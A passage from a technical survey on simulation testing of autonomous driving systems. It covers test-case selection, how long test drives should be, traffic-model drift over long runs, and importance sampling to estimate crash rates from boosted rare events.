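| 2 | Clear | Dusk | Medium | City main road |
| 3 | Clear | Night | Heavy | Motorway |
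| 4 | Rain | Day | Medium | Motorway |
| 5 | Rain | Dusk | Heavy | Residential |
| 6 | Rain | Night | Light | City main road |
| 7 | Fog | Day | Heavy | City main road |
| 8 | Fog | Dusk | Light | Motorway |
| 9 | Fog | Night | Medium | Residential |

This is an efficient way to look for faults that need two conditions at once, such as a camera that fails on wet roads at night. But the nine drives include only a third of the possible three-way combinations, so a fault that needs fog, darkness and heavy traffic together could be missed. One long drive can pass through all three road types, so the design only has to vary the other conditions.

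The design includes as many drives in fog as in clear weather, so its raw failure rate does not estimate the rate in any real place. Reweighting the results would also be unreliable, because each combination is driven only once. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) combine PICT, a program that generates such designs, with a clustering step that picks out typical cases. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats an objection from earlier work that combinatorial methods offer no systematic way to decide what coverage is meaningful.

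They also work less well for continuous quantities, such as speeds and gaps, which must first be divided into levels. *Full coverage test cases generating method for automated driving system* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the parameters of a single type of event. By the paper's measure, combinatorial testing covered 86.5% of the possible values, only slightly more than the 84.3% covered by plain random sampling, which takes less planning. The paper's own method covered 100%.

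Procedural generation uses roads invented by a program instead of a real map. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assemble networks from real road elements and control their complexity, so a tester can make a network harder until the system fails. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest between six programs that tried to generate roads on which two driving systems would fail. Testers can use such roads only to find faults, not to estimate a failure rate. Estimating a rate would require knowing how often cars drive on each kind of generated road, and some of these roads, such as an invented string of hairpins, have no real traffic.

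### Does a variety of roads produce a variety of driving?

Much of this work assumes that differently shaped roads make a car behave differently. Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2022) observed that nobody had tested this assumption and published a plan for doing so, *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, before running the analysis. They published the results under the same title in June 2026.

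The data covered more than 97,000 two-lane roads from the 2022 edition of the road-generation contest, some random and some from three of the generators. Two driving systems had driven them, with the sole task of staying in their lane. BeamNG.AI, which comes with the BeamNG simulator, receives the exact shape of the road in advance and plans the fastest path that keeps mostly to its lane. Dave2 is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering.

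Klikovits and colleagues planned to draw random sets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 roads, with 100 sets of each size where computing time allowed, and to calculate two numbers for every set. The first was the variety of the road shapes, for which they compared 53 measures, six more than planned. Most of these measures calculate a distance between each pair of roads in the set, such as the area between their curves, and then combine the distances.

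The second number measured the variety of the driving. The simulator had recorded speed, acceleration, braking, steering and position in the lane about ten times a second. For each road, Klikovits and colleagues planned to take the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each measurement, 20 numbers in all. The distance between two drives is the distance between their lists of numbers after scaling, and an entropy formula turns the distances within a set into one figure.

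The two kinds of variety were strongly correlated. The best road measure, Feature Map, had a correlation of 0.95 with the variety of driving and took very little time to compute. The correlation also held for sets that mixed roads of different lengths, so a planner does not have to correct for length before comparing routes. A planner can therefore compare thousands of candidate routes by shape alone and simulate only a varied selection.

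The finding covers less than the title suggests, because the tests involved only lane keeping, without junctions or other traffic. On an empty road, little besides the road's shape makes a car steer or brake. On a city drive, a cyclist may affect steering and braking more than a curve does. Larger sets of roads also tend to have more variety in both road shape and driving, so a correlation across sets of different sizes may partly reflect size. Testers want to find failures, and varied driving is only a proxy for that.

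In *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2026) group roads by shape and by how the system drove them, then keep representatives of each group. Their method requires runs from an earlier version of the software, so it seems best suited to choosing which drives to repeat after an update.

### Choosing cases from human driving

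Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), a team led from Virginia Tech, tried to combine a realistic mix of cases with good coverage of rare ones in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*. They started from an American study that recorded ordinary people driving about 33 million miles. They first set the number of 15-second segments for each driver in proportion to the driver's total driving time, then picked that many at random from the driver's recordings. This produced about 300,000 segments.

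They discarded segments with incomplete data, very low speeds or no vehicle within 60 metres, which left 55,920 segments of normal driving, and then added 90 crashes. They described every segment by 48 numbers, such as the lowest speed and the closest distance to another vehicle, and reduced the whole pool to 118 test cases.

The first of two steps selects cases that are as unlike each other as possible, by minimising the average similarity between pairs. This favours unusual cases, so 77 of the 118 selected lay further from the centre of the data than 99% of the pool. The second step corrects this imbalance by weighting the cases so that the set resembles the whole pool. An unusual case may receive a weight below 0.001, and a routine one may receive more than 0.02.

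On the team's measures, where lower is better, simple random selection matched the real mix more closely than the team's method did (0.006 against 0.020) but scored far worse for spread (0.391 against 0.067). A rival method that concentrated on extremes had the best spread (0.034) but matched real driving poorly (0.318).

The weights also turn test results into a crash rate. If *f*ⱼ is 1 when the system crashes in case *j* and 0 otherwise, *d*ⱼ is the distance driven and λⱼ is the weight, then

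crash rate = Γ × (λ₁*f*₁ + λ₂*f*₂ + …) ÷ (λ₁*d*₁ + λ₂*d*₂ + …)

The factor Γ corrects for the discarded segments and for the pool containing far more crashes than ordinary driving. Dividing the result by the human rate, one crash per 367,000 miles, gives how many times riskier the system is than a human driver.

Qian and colleagues checked the formula by treating the human drivers, rather than an actual driving system, as the system under test. This should give a ratio of 1, and they got 1.18, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 3.14. The result is reassuring, but the interval is so wide that the formula could have been wrong by a factor of two and still passed. They also showed that the ratio depends heavily on which cases a system fails. Five failures in rare cases gave a ratio of 0.0001, while five that included common cases gave 13.9.

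The second figure looks much too low. Three of those five cases had weights above 0.02, so together they represent more than 6% of the pool, nearly all of which is normal driving. A system that crashed in 6% of ordinary 15-second segments would crash about every four minutes. At the average speed in the recordings, that is one crash every 1.7 miles, or roughly 200,000 times the human rate. The problem seems to be that Γ, which is meant to correct for the surplus of crashes, scales down every failure, including those in normal segments, which had no surplus. The ranking of failures by weight makes sense, but the ratios need a different correction before anyone relies on them.

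A set of 15-second clips cannot replace long drives either, for the reasons Tan and colleagues gave about short recordings. The set also leaves out single-vehicle crashes, so it would not include a car that drifts off an empty road. Planners of long drives can still use the two-step method by choosing a varied selection from a pool of candidate routes and then weighting it to match real trips.

### A few very long drives or many medium ones?

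Suppose the budget allows 2,000 situations. The planner could divide them into 20 drives of 100 situations each, roughly as in CARLA's official validation set, or into 200 drives of ten each.

Equal totals don't provide equal information, because situations within one drive resemble each other. They share the same weather, light and part of town, and an early mistake may affect what follows. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if situations from the same drive are no more alike than those from different drives, and 1 if every situation in a drive has the same outcome.

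Even a small ρ can make repeated failures within a drive much more likely. If a system fails 2% of situations overall and ρ is 0.05, then once it has failed one situation in a drive, its chance of failing any given other situation in that drive is 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 7%.

With *m* situations per drive, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

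design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of situations by the design effect gives the number of independent situations that would provide the same information. For 20 drives of 100 situations with ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 2,000 situations are equivalent to about 2,000 ÷ 5.95 = 336 independent ones.

| Drives | Situations per drive | Design effect | Equivalent independent situations |
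|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 39 |
| 20 | 100 | 5.95 | 336 |
| 50 | 40 | 2.95 | 678 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.45 | 1,379 |

If the system fails in 5% of situations, 2,000 independent situations would be enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. With 336, the margin is about 2.3 points.

Making the drives longer soon adds little. A drive of any length is worth at most 1/ρ independent situations, which is 20 in this example, and a drive of 100 situations is already worth 17. Doubling the length of all 20 drives would raise the total from 336 to 365, whereas doubling the number of drives would raise it to 672.

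Short drives have costs of their own, since the simulator has to load the map and run until the traffic has settled. If starting a drive costs as much as simulating *c* situations, the most informative length for a given budget is

*m* = √(*c* × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ at 0.05 and a start-up overhead equivalent to five situations, this comes to about ten situations per drive. If the overhead is equivalent to 20 situations, it is about 19. Many medium-length drives are therefore usually the better choice for estimating a failure rate.

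The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, and a planner should estimate ρ from a trial batch. In a batch of 20 drives, each with 100 situations and a 5% failure rate, the number of failures per drive would have a variance of about 4.75 if situations were independent. A variance of 28 would mean a design effect of nearly six. ρ will differ between kinds of failure. Skidding depends on the weather, which may be the same for the whole drive, while misreading a faded sign may depend more on the individual junction. Changing the weather and the type of district along the way should lower ρ, because the situations in a drive then share fewer conditions.

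Testers can easily overestimate how many independent samples they have. If it rains on five of the 20 drives, the tester has 500 situations in the rain but only five rainy drives, and one unusual drive can distort any conclusion about rain. Repeating the same 20 routes with new traffic reduces the effect of chance on each route's result, but it does not add routes. If the 20 happen to include too many awkward junctions, every repeat will too.

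This arithmetic does not apply to faults that appear only in long drives. A deadlock that takes half an hour to develop will not occur in a ten-minute trip, however many trips the tester runs. It makes sense to use most of the budget for medium drives, keep a few very long ones for such faults, and record the results of those long drives separately from the failure rate.

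## Keeping simulated traffic realistic over a long drive

A carefully chosen route is useful only if the simulated traffic stays realistic until the end of the drive. Recorded traffic is the most realistic, but it lasts only a few seconds. Designers of long drives therefore rely either on hand-written rules, which are easy to understand but crude, or on learned models, whose traffic is more realistic at first but tends to become less realistic as the drive goes on.

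### Why recordings run out

To replay a recording, a simulator puts the ego vehicle in the place of the car that made it and moves all other road users exactly as they moved in the recording. This works as long as the ego vehicle drives much as the original car did. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind does not slow down and runs into it. If it turns left where the original car went straight, it enters a street with no recorded traffic, while the recorded vehicles drive out of range. The recording also has no states for traffic lights that the original car never approached.

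Engineers call the loss of realism as a simulated drive moves away from its starting data "simulation drift". It sets in quickly. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 126 metres in the 9.1 seconds of a Waymo recording, and the maps in the public data set cover only the area the car could reach in that time. To simulate whole trips, Tan and colleagues had to obtain larger maps that extended a kilometre in every direction from the car's path.

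Traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle prevents the rear-end collision, but the streets can still empty. Yang, Tan and Krähenbühl (2025), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation*, ran several learned traffic models for 30 seconds. One of them, SMART, controls only the road users present at the start. In one example, most of these had left the area after 18 seconds, and the ego vehicle drove on through empty streets. In long runs of SceneDiffuser, an earlier Waymo model, the road users instead come to a standstill, because the model is built on the assumption that everyone near the ego vehicle at the start stays near it. A driving system could complete either run without a collision but also without dealing with much traffic.

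### Rules for adding and removing vehicles

The established simulators use rules to add and remove vehicles. In SUMO, an open-source simulator of city traffic, the user gives each vehicle a departure time and a route. The vehicle enters when there is room for it and leaves at its destination. According to Tan and colleagues, MetaDrive places vehicles at random points on its map and recycles any that stray too far from the ego vehicle.

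In CARLA, a module called the Traffic Manager controls the simulated traffic. The official tutorial, *Traffic manager*, starts by placing vehicles at random around the city. According to the module's documentation, *Traffic Manager*, these vehicles have no destinations. Each picks a direction at random at every junction and keeps driving indefinitely, so the total number of vehicles stays the same, but many take unrealistic routes. Suppose that 95 of every 100 real drivers stay on the main road where a small lane branches off. If the Traffic Manager picks both directions equally often, it sends half of its vehicles down the lane. After a while, the traffic on each street depends on the shape of the road network rather than on where people want to go.

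Some default settings could also distort a test. Background vehicles drive at 70% of the speed limit, so an ego vehicle keeping to a 50 km/h limit will keep catching up with cars travelling at 35 km/h. At junctions without lights, vehicles go in order of arrival, and those already on a roundabout may give way to those entering. Background vehicles' brake lights and indicators stay off unless the tester switches on automatic updates, which could put a camera-based system at a disadvantage. Testers can correct the speeds and the lights with a line or two of code, but CARLA lists the priority rules as unfinished work.

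Very large maps bring back the problem of empty streets. CARLA (2021) introduced maps of up to 10,000 square kilometres in version 0.9.12. The simulator loads the landscape around the ego vehicle in tiles and unloads the tiles it leaves behind. CARLA's *Large maps overview* explains that other vehicles become dormant beyond a set distance, which means the simulator does not draw them and normally stops calculating their physics until they are back in range. If dormant vehicles stay where they are, the ego vehicle drives away from its traffic. The source code therefore includes a setting for how close to the ego vehicle other vehicles may respawn. The tester should check that this distance is large enough for them to appear out of sight.

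Rule-based traffic has an advantage on long drives because it doesn't start from a recording and so can't drift away from one. The traffic is about as artificial in the fiftieth minute as in the first. The main exception is jams, which can form when background vehicles block each other. The Traffic Manager can also repeat its behaviour exactly if the tester fixes its random seed and the conditions are the same.

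### How SceneDiffuser++ generates a trip

SceneDiffuser++, the Waymo world model, learns from recordings when to add and remove road users. It treats a scene as a table with 128 rows, one for each possible road user, and one column for every tenth of a second. Each cell holds a position relative to the ego vehicle, a heading, a size and a type (car, pedestrian or cyclist).

Each cell also holds a validity value, which shows whether the recording car's sensors detected that road user at that moment. A car that turns into the street changes from invalid to valid, and one that drives away changes back. The same value covers hidden road users, so a pedestrian who walks behind a bus becomes invalid for a second or two and then valid again. Because validity depends on what Waymo's sensors could detect, the simulated traffic may not suit a car with different sensors.

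The model fills in the table by diffusion, a method better known from image generators. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network to remove random noise that they had added to recorded tables. To simulate traffic, they give the network the columns for the recent past and fill the future columns with pure noise, which the network removes in 32 steps to produce a plausible continuation.

An absent road user has no position, so the researchers had to decide what the network should learn for empty cells. Training it to produce zeros made learning unstable, because a car's position would jump to zero whenever the car went out of sight. Ignoring the empty cells in training left meaningless numbers in them, which went back into the network at the next step and spoiled its later output. The researchers solved this by setting the empty cells to zero but scoring the network only on their validity,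 meaning whether a road user is present. During generation, they multiply each cell's other values by its predicted validity after every step. If the network is 80% confident that a car is present, the car's values shrink by a fifth, and they fade to zero if that confidence disappears.

A second table lists each traffic light's position, colour and validity value. The network processes both tables together, so the movements of cars and the colours of lights can depend on each other. A simulated car can then stop at a red light that did not exist in any recording.

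A trip consists of many short rounds:

1. The world model generates the next few seconds for the background traffic and the lights, while the ego vehicle's driver separately plans its own path.
2. The simulator plays four seconds of both.
3. The world model and the driver each receive what happened, and the next round begins.

Neither receives the other's plans in advance. A one-minute trip takes 15 rounds, and a five-minute trip takes 75. When a road user has been gone long enough, a new one can take over its row, so the total number of road users over a trip has no limit.

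In this way, a model trained on 9.1-second clips can simulate minutes of traffic. The clips show many cars arriving, leaving and passing out of sight. They are too short to show slower patterns, such as a queue that builds up over several minutes, and few can show a full traffic light cycle.

### Comparing simulated and recorded traffic

After the first few seconds, a simulated trip has no recorded counterpart, so it makes no sense to ask whether each car is in the right place. Tan and colleagues instead compare the overall mix. They cut the simulated trips into windows as long as a recording and measure several features of each window, such as how many road users appear in it. They then make one histogram of the simulated values and one of the recorded values, and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. If a share *p*ᵢ of the simulated values and a share *q*ᵢ of the recorded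 ones fall in bin *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the average of *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ, then

JS = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

Identical histograms give 0, and histograms with no overlap give 1. (Some of the published values exceed 0.69, the maximum with natural logarithms, so the scale presumably does run to 1.)

For example, suppose that 20% of recorded windows have light traffic, 60% medium and 20% heavy, while the simulator produces 60%, 30% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.12, which may look small even though the simulated streets are clearly too quiet. The divergence also does not indicate whether the simulated streets are too quiet or too busy.

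The measure can also fail to detect traffic in the wrong places. The two histograms could match perfectly even if a simulator put rush-hour traffic on village roads and village traffic in the city centre.

### One minute of traffic

In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues simulated 60-second trips and compared SceneDiffuser++ with the older SceneDiffuser and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as ways of controlling the background traffic. IDM is a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its preferred speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. In the runs below, SceneDiffuser++ also drove the ego vehicle, and lower values are better.

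| Feature | IDM | SceneDiffuser | SceneDiffuser++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of road users | 0.3967 | 0.5373 | 0.3053 |
| Number entering | 0.6255 | 0.6921 | 0.2120 |
| Number leaving | 0.5170 | 0.5718 | 0.2085 |
| Distance at which they enter | 0.5250 | 0.3746 | 0.1183 |
| Distance at which they leave | 0.5384 | 0.2514 | 0.1094 |
| Average speed | 0.2840 | 0.4562 | 0.3061 |
| Share off the road | 0.2056 | 0.2384 | 0.1595 |
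| Share in collisions | 0.2990 | 0.3812 | 0.4194 |

SceneDiffuser++ was far better on arrivals and departures, which is unsurprising because neither of the other methods adds road users after the first window. The experiment did not include a simulator that adds vehicles by rule, as MetaDrive does, which would have been a harder comparison. The results therefore show that adding traffic is better than not adding any, but not how much better a learned model is than a simple rule.

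SceneDiffuser++ had worse collision results than both rival methods, whichever model controlled the ego vehicle. Tan and colleagues explain that it adds vehicles without information about where the ego vehicle will go before the next round, so it can place one directly in the ego vehicle's path. The other methods add no vehicles, which leaves fewer to hit. These figures are divergences rather than crash rates, but real recordings contain so few collisions that the simulated traffic almost certainly had too many.

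The paper also says that the share of road users off the road is less realistic with SceneDiffuser++ than with the other two methods, and attributes this to the many parked cars that the model adds to car parks. Its figures show a less realistic share in only one of six comparisons. When the older SceneDiffuser drove the ego vehicle, the divergence was 0.1345 for SceneDiffuser++ and 0.0846 for IDM. SceneDiffuser++ did better in the other five.

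Shorter rounds reduce the collision problem but make the amount of traffic less realistic. Cutting the rounds from four seconds to one lowered the collision divergence from 0.4194 to 0.3118 but raised the divergence in the number of road users from 0.3053 to 0.3463. With eight-second rounds, the figures were 0.4478 and 0.2775. The model seems to need several seconds to plan arrivals well, but the longer it plans ahead, the less it can respond to the ego vehicle, which at 50 km/h travels 56 metres in a four-second round.

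### From 30 seconds to five minutes

Tan and colleagues also ran SceneDiffuser++ for different lengths of time. The paper's overall scores are hard to use because the same 60-second run scores 0.2423 in one table and 0.2046 in another, but the scores for individual features are consistent.

| Feature | 30 s | 60 s | 120 s | 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of road users | 0.2526 | 0.3053 | 0.3457 | 0.4018 |
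| Number entering | 0.1947 | 0.2120 | 0.2268 | 0.2758 |
| Distance at which they enter | 0.1195 | 0.1183 | 0.1195 | 0.1248 |
| Share off the road | 0.1165 | 0.1595 | 0.1950 | 0.2084 |
| Share in collisions | 0.4128 | 0.4194 | 0.4172 | 0.4104 |
| Share breaking traffic-light rules | 0.1579 | 0.1625 | 0.1715 | 0.2243 |

The model keeps adding vehicles at sensible distances, but the number of road users gradually becomes less realistic. After five minutes, it diverges about as much as it does after one minute with IDM, which never adds any. Collisions, by contrast, are unrealistic from the start and hardly change, which suggests that they come from the way the model adds vehicles and not from errors that build up.

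Each figure is an average over the whole run, so it understates how unrealistic the traffic is by the end. If the first part of a long run is like a short run, subtraction gives the average for each later part. The divergence in the number of road users is then 0.25 in the first 30 seconds, 0.36 in the next 30 seconds, 0.39 in the second minute and 0.44 in the last three minutes. Much of the loss of realism occurs in the first minute, and realism continues to decline more slowly after that.

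Five minutes at city speeds covers only about a third of a typical official CARLA validation route, and these figures don't show whether the decline would level off later. The ego vehicle also had no destination when a SceneDiffuser model drove it, so these runs show how realistic the traffic was but not how well a car can complete a trip through it.

### Later traffic models

At about the same time, Yang and colleagues took a different approach with InfGen, a model that produces traffic as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Every half second, InfGen moves each road user and marks whether to keep or remove it. It then adds new ones, one at a time, until it produces a token that starts the next step. Because the model takes account of the vehicles already there each time it adds one, it can fill a street without placing two cars in the same spot.

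Over 30 seconds, the model's count of road users around the ego vehicle was off by 8.1 on average, compared with 12.0 for SMART and 12.2 for CatK, which, like SMART, adds no new road users. The error also grew about half as fast. A tester who scores only how vehicles move could easily miss this difference, because cars can move quite naturally even as the street empties. When Yang and colleagues switched off arrivals and departures in all three models and scored only movement, the results were almost identical (0.743, 0.743 and 0.732, where higher is better).

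Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, build their simulator, RosettaSim, around a language model. They noticed that traffic movements, like words, include a few very common ones, such as cruising and standing still, and many rare ones. A small language model needed little retraining to predict these movements.

In 30-second runs, RosettaSim scored 0.785 for the realism of arrivals and departures, against 0.764 for InfGen. For interactions between vehicles, it scored 0.766, against 0.828 for SMART. Xiao and colleagues attribute SMART's better score to its thinner traffic, which creates fewer chances for collisions. SceneDiffuser++ had the same disadvantage. Choosing a simulator by collision score alone would tend to favor the one with the least traffic. RosettaSim still removes vehicles by a simple rule.

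Neither team tested runs as long as those of SceneDiffuser++. Yang and colleagues say they wanted to go beyond five minutes, but the ego vehicle often reached the edge of the available map within 30 seconds.

### Models that generate camera images

All these models produce positions and outlines, which is enough for testing the planning part of a driving system. A system that works directly from camera images also needs pictures. A graphics engine such as CARLA's can draw them, but they look artificial. Some newer world models generate realistic video instead.

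*HorizonDrive* (2026) describes a model that generates video for a single camera ten frames at a time, continuing each batch from the last 11 frames. This makes it prone to its own kind of drift. The model learns from real video but has to continue from video it has generated, which contains small flaws. It reproduces and enlarges these flaws, so edges blur, road markings bend and eventually the scene stops making sense.

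The remedy is to train the model on its own mistakes. The developers let it run for several batches, then gave it the flawed frames as a starting point and trained it to produce the real video that should have followed. They then used this model to train a faster one. On test clips of up to about 20 seconds, image quality stayed stable through 19 batches, while that of a rival method, Self-Forcing++, declined steadily. Runs of about a minute also look coherent, but the developers show these only as examples, without measurements.

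Speed is another limit. On one high-end graphics card, a second of video takes 1.8 seconds to generate at 256 × 512 pixels and 5.8 seconds at 384 × 768. A 15-minute drive filmed by one camera would take 27 minutes to generate at the lower resolution and 87 minutes at the higher one.

Driving systems usually need views from several cameras that agree with one another. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) presents a model that generates up to seven views at once. To limit drift, it first builds a three-dimensional reconstruction from real recordings of the place. At each step it renders this reconstruction from the new camera positions and uses the result as a guide, so buildings and road markings that the original cameras recorded stay in place. The reconstruction cannot help in streets that those cameras never reached, and a long drive soon enters such streets unless somebody has recorded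 the whole route.

The longest seven-camera example lasts 45 seconds. Measurements on shorter public clips suggest that quality still falls with length, especially with several cameras. These measurements use the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the generated images are more realistic. With one camera, it rose from 12.1 for 21 frames to 25.6 for 211 frames. With six cameras, it rose from 19.6 to 58.9. HorizonDrive's one-camera score rose from 12.5 to 13.8 over the same frame counts, although the two teams may have tested somewhat differently.

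| Simulator | What it generates | Longest run with measurements | Longer examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SceneDiffuser++ | Positions and traffic lights | 5 minutes | None |
| InfGen | Positions | 30 seconds | None |
| RosettaSim | Positions | 30 seconds | None |
| HorizonDrive | Video, one camera | About 20 seconds | About 1 minute |
| Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0 | Video, up to seven cameras | About 20 seconds | 45 seconds |

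Other models fall in the same range. The comparison in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* lists X-World at about 24 seconds with seven cameras. It gives only "minutes" for OmniDreams, HorizonDrive and Xiaomi's own model, so the word may refer to the length a model can produce rather than a length anyone has measured.

Both video models also take the positions of other road users as input, so a long drive with generated images still needs a separate traffic model to supply those positions.

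Even short generated drives can be useful for comparing software. Xiaomi's team tested six versions of a driving system in its simulator and on real roads, and the versions ranked in the same order in both settings, for dangerous lane changes and for late braking. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because the two scores run in opposite directions. With only six versions, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.99 to −0.24, so the agreement is encouraging but could partly be luck.

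### Checking a drive for drift

The simplest check is to count the road users within a fixed distance of the ego vehicle, say 60 metres, and plot the number against time. The tester then draws the same plot from recordings made on similar roads at similar times of day. A simulated count that moves steadily away from the recorded level is a sign of drift, even if every car behaves well. Counting stationary vehicles separately is useful in CARLA because a growing jam leaves the total unchanged.

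Other features, such as speeds, gaps between vehicles, and the number and distance of arrivals, also need to be measured minute by minute. An average over the whole drive can hide unrealistic traffic near the end, as it did in the five-minute runs of SceneDiffuser++.

Anyone who uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this should first find out how large it is when nothing is wrong. Two random samples of the same traffic never have identical histograms. With *B* bins and samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent windows, the divergence from chance alone is roughly

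(*B* − 1)/(8 ln 2) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

With 20 bins and 100 windows in each sample, this is about 0.07, so a value of 0.08 would mean very little. The real figure is higher because windows from the same drive resemble each other. Splitting the recordings into two halves by drive and comparing them gives a more reliable baseline.

Xiao and colleagues point out that comparing a simulated motorway drive with a whole data set of recordings penalises it for being fast, because most recordings are of slow city traffic. Their method cuts the drive into short segments and compares each one only with the recorded scenes most similar to it. They tested this on 63 variants of two traffic models in eight-second runs, which are short enough to compare car by car with the original recordings. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the car-by-car scores, compared with 0.74 for the older method.

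Matching a simulated drive to similar recordings can hide errors, however. If a simulated street has emptied, the most similar recordings will be of empty streets, so the drive will look realistic. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by comparing arrivals and departures with the whole data set. Another way is to match recordings by road type and time of day, not by the amount of traffic.

The ego vehicle's driving can also be mistaken for drift. With SceneDiffuser++ controlling the traffic, the divergence in average speed was 0.31 when it also drove the ego vehicle and 0.59 when IDM did. To separate the two effects, a tester can run the same simple, well-understood driver along the route in every version of the simulator and check the traffic on those runs before testing the real system.

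Some faults are easier to catch with direct rules than with statistics:

- **Vehicles that appear too close.** Flag any vehicle that appears in the ego vehicle's path within its stopping distance, including the distance covered before the brakes act. A collision with such a vehicle is no evidence against the driving system.
- **Traffic lights that stick or conflict.** Check how long each colour lasts and whether crossing streams ever have green together. Tan and colleagues scored only the changes from one colour to another, which would not reveal a light that stays red for ten minutes.
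- **Images that do not follow the controls.** Estimate the camera's path from the generated video and compare it with the path the car was meant to take. In *HorizonDrive*, the average error in direction was 2.6 degrees, against 3.3 to 3.8 for three rival methods.

If the ego vehicle fails more often late in a drive, either the traffic or the driving system may have changed. To find out which, the tester can choose a junction and start some drives one minute away from it and others ten minutes away, with the same simulated time of day and weather. If the longer drives fail more often at the junction and the traffic around them also looks different, drift in the traffic is the likely cause. If they fail more often but the traffic looks the same, the driving system may be getting worse with time.

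These checks also show how long a drive can usefully be. It is best to set that limit from trial runs, before looking at any failures, because a tester who has already seen the failures may be tempted to blame inconvenient ones on the simulator.

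## Making rare events occur often enough to test

Simulated traffic can pass every check for realism and still make a poor test, because real driving is mostly uneventful and a free-running drive through realistic traffic is too.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the crash rate in Michigan at 3 per million miles, or about one crash every 536,000 kilometres. A car travelling nonstop at 50 km/h would take 447 days to cover that distance. Dangerous moments that don't end in a crash are also rare. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations of two driving systems, each driven for 2,000 kilometres in motorway traffic modelled on real drivers. Neither system crashed, and no other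 car cut in less than 1.5 seconds ahead of them.

Testers can make rare events more common in three ways. They can script events at fixed places, as on the official CARLA routes, which have one about every 124 metres. They can keep traffic normal but raise the chance that a nearby road user does something dangerous at a chosen moment. Or they can describe a road user's behaviour, such as running across the road to catch a bus, and use a language model to control the road user accordingly.

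| Remedy | Who or what chooses the event | Natural frequency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted events | The test designer | Unknown unless somebody measures it | Covers only events the designer thought of |
| Adversarial traffic | The simulator, at moments it calculates to be dangerous | Comes from the traffic model | Limited to behaviour in the traffic model |
| Written instructions | The designer writes a role and a language model acts it out | Unknown | Slow, and the model does not always follow the role |

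### Importance sampling

A simulator that makes dangerous events more common also makes crashes more common, so the raw crash rate is far too high. The standard correction is importance sampling, which gives each crash a weight:

weight = natural probability of the event ÷ simulated probability of the event

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights divided by the distance driven.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once per 10,000 kilometres on real roads, and the simulator makes this happen once per 10 kilometres. The cut-ins are 1,000 times too common, so a crash caused by one has a weight of 1/1,000. If the ego vehicle has 20 such crashes in 10,000 simulated kilometres, the weights add up to 0.02. Dividing by the distance gives 0.000002 crashes per kilometre, or 2 per million kilometres.

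Counting the cut-ins gives the same answer. The drive contained about 1,000 of them, and the ego vehicle crashed in 2%. A million kilometres of real driving would contain 100 cut-ins, so at the same 2% rate there would be two crashes. With 20 crashes observed, the 95% interval for the crash rate runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per million kilometres. Without boosting, the tester would have to simulate 10 million kilometres to see 20 crashes.

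This example is simple because each crash depends on a single cut-in. On a long drive, the simulator changes the odds of many choices, and the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them, including those that turned out harmless. Suppose a driver beside the ego vehicle has a natural chance of 0.001 of cutting in during the next second, and the simulator raises it to 0.1. If the driver cuts in, the ratio is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. If not, it is 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. The average ratio is

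0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 1

so the boosting does not push the estimate up or down on average. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

A product of many ratios can still vary enormously. If 50 such drivers in a row stay in their lanes, the drive has a weight of about 185, and a crash at the end of it could outweigh thousands of other crashes. The simulator therefore has to boost only a few choices and select them well.

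### How the estimate can go wrong

An error in the natural frequency causes a proportional error in the estimated crash rate. If close cut-ins actually happen once per 2,000 kilometres, the correct weight is 1/200 and the crash rate is 10 per million kilometres, five times the estimate. Simulating ten times as far would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The natural and simulated frequencies must also describe the same event. A tester who counts every cut-in on real roads but simulates only the tightest ones will overestimate the crash rate.

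A failure that the boosted traffic never triggers is harder to notice. Suppose the same system also hits pedestrians who step out from behind buses, at a rate of 5 per million kilometres, and the simulator has no such pedestrians. The estimate stays at 2 when the true figure is 7, and nothing in the results shows that 5 are missing. The estimate is unbiased only if every naturally occurring event that can cause a crash has a probability above zero in the simulation.

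Even that is not enough in practice. If the pedestrians appear only at their natural rate, a crash with one of them has a weight of 1, and a test of 10,000 kilometres has about a 5% chance of including such a crash. Most tests will include none and give an estimate of about 2 crashes per million kilometres, while the few that include one will give about 102. The average over many tests is the correct 7, but almost any single test is misleading. The tests without such a crash will also give a narrow interval, because its width depends only on the crashes that occurred.

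### Adversarial moves at chosen moments

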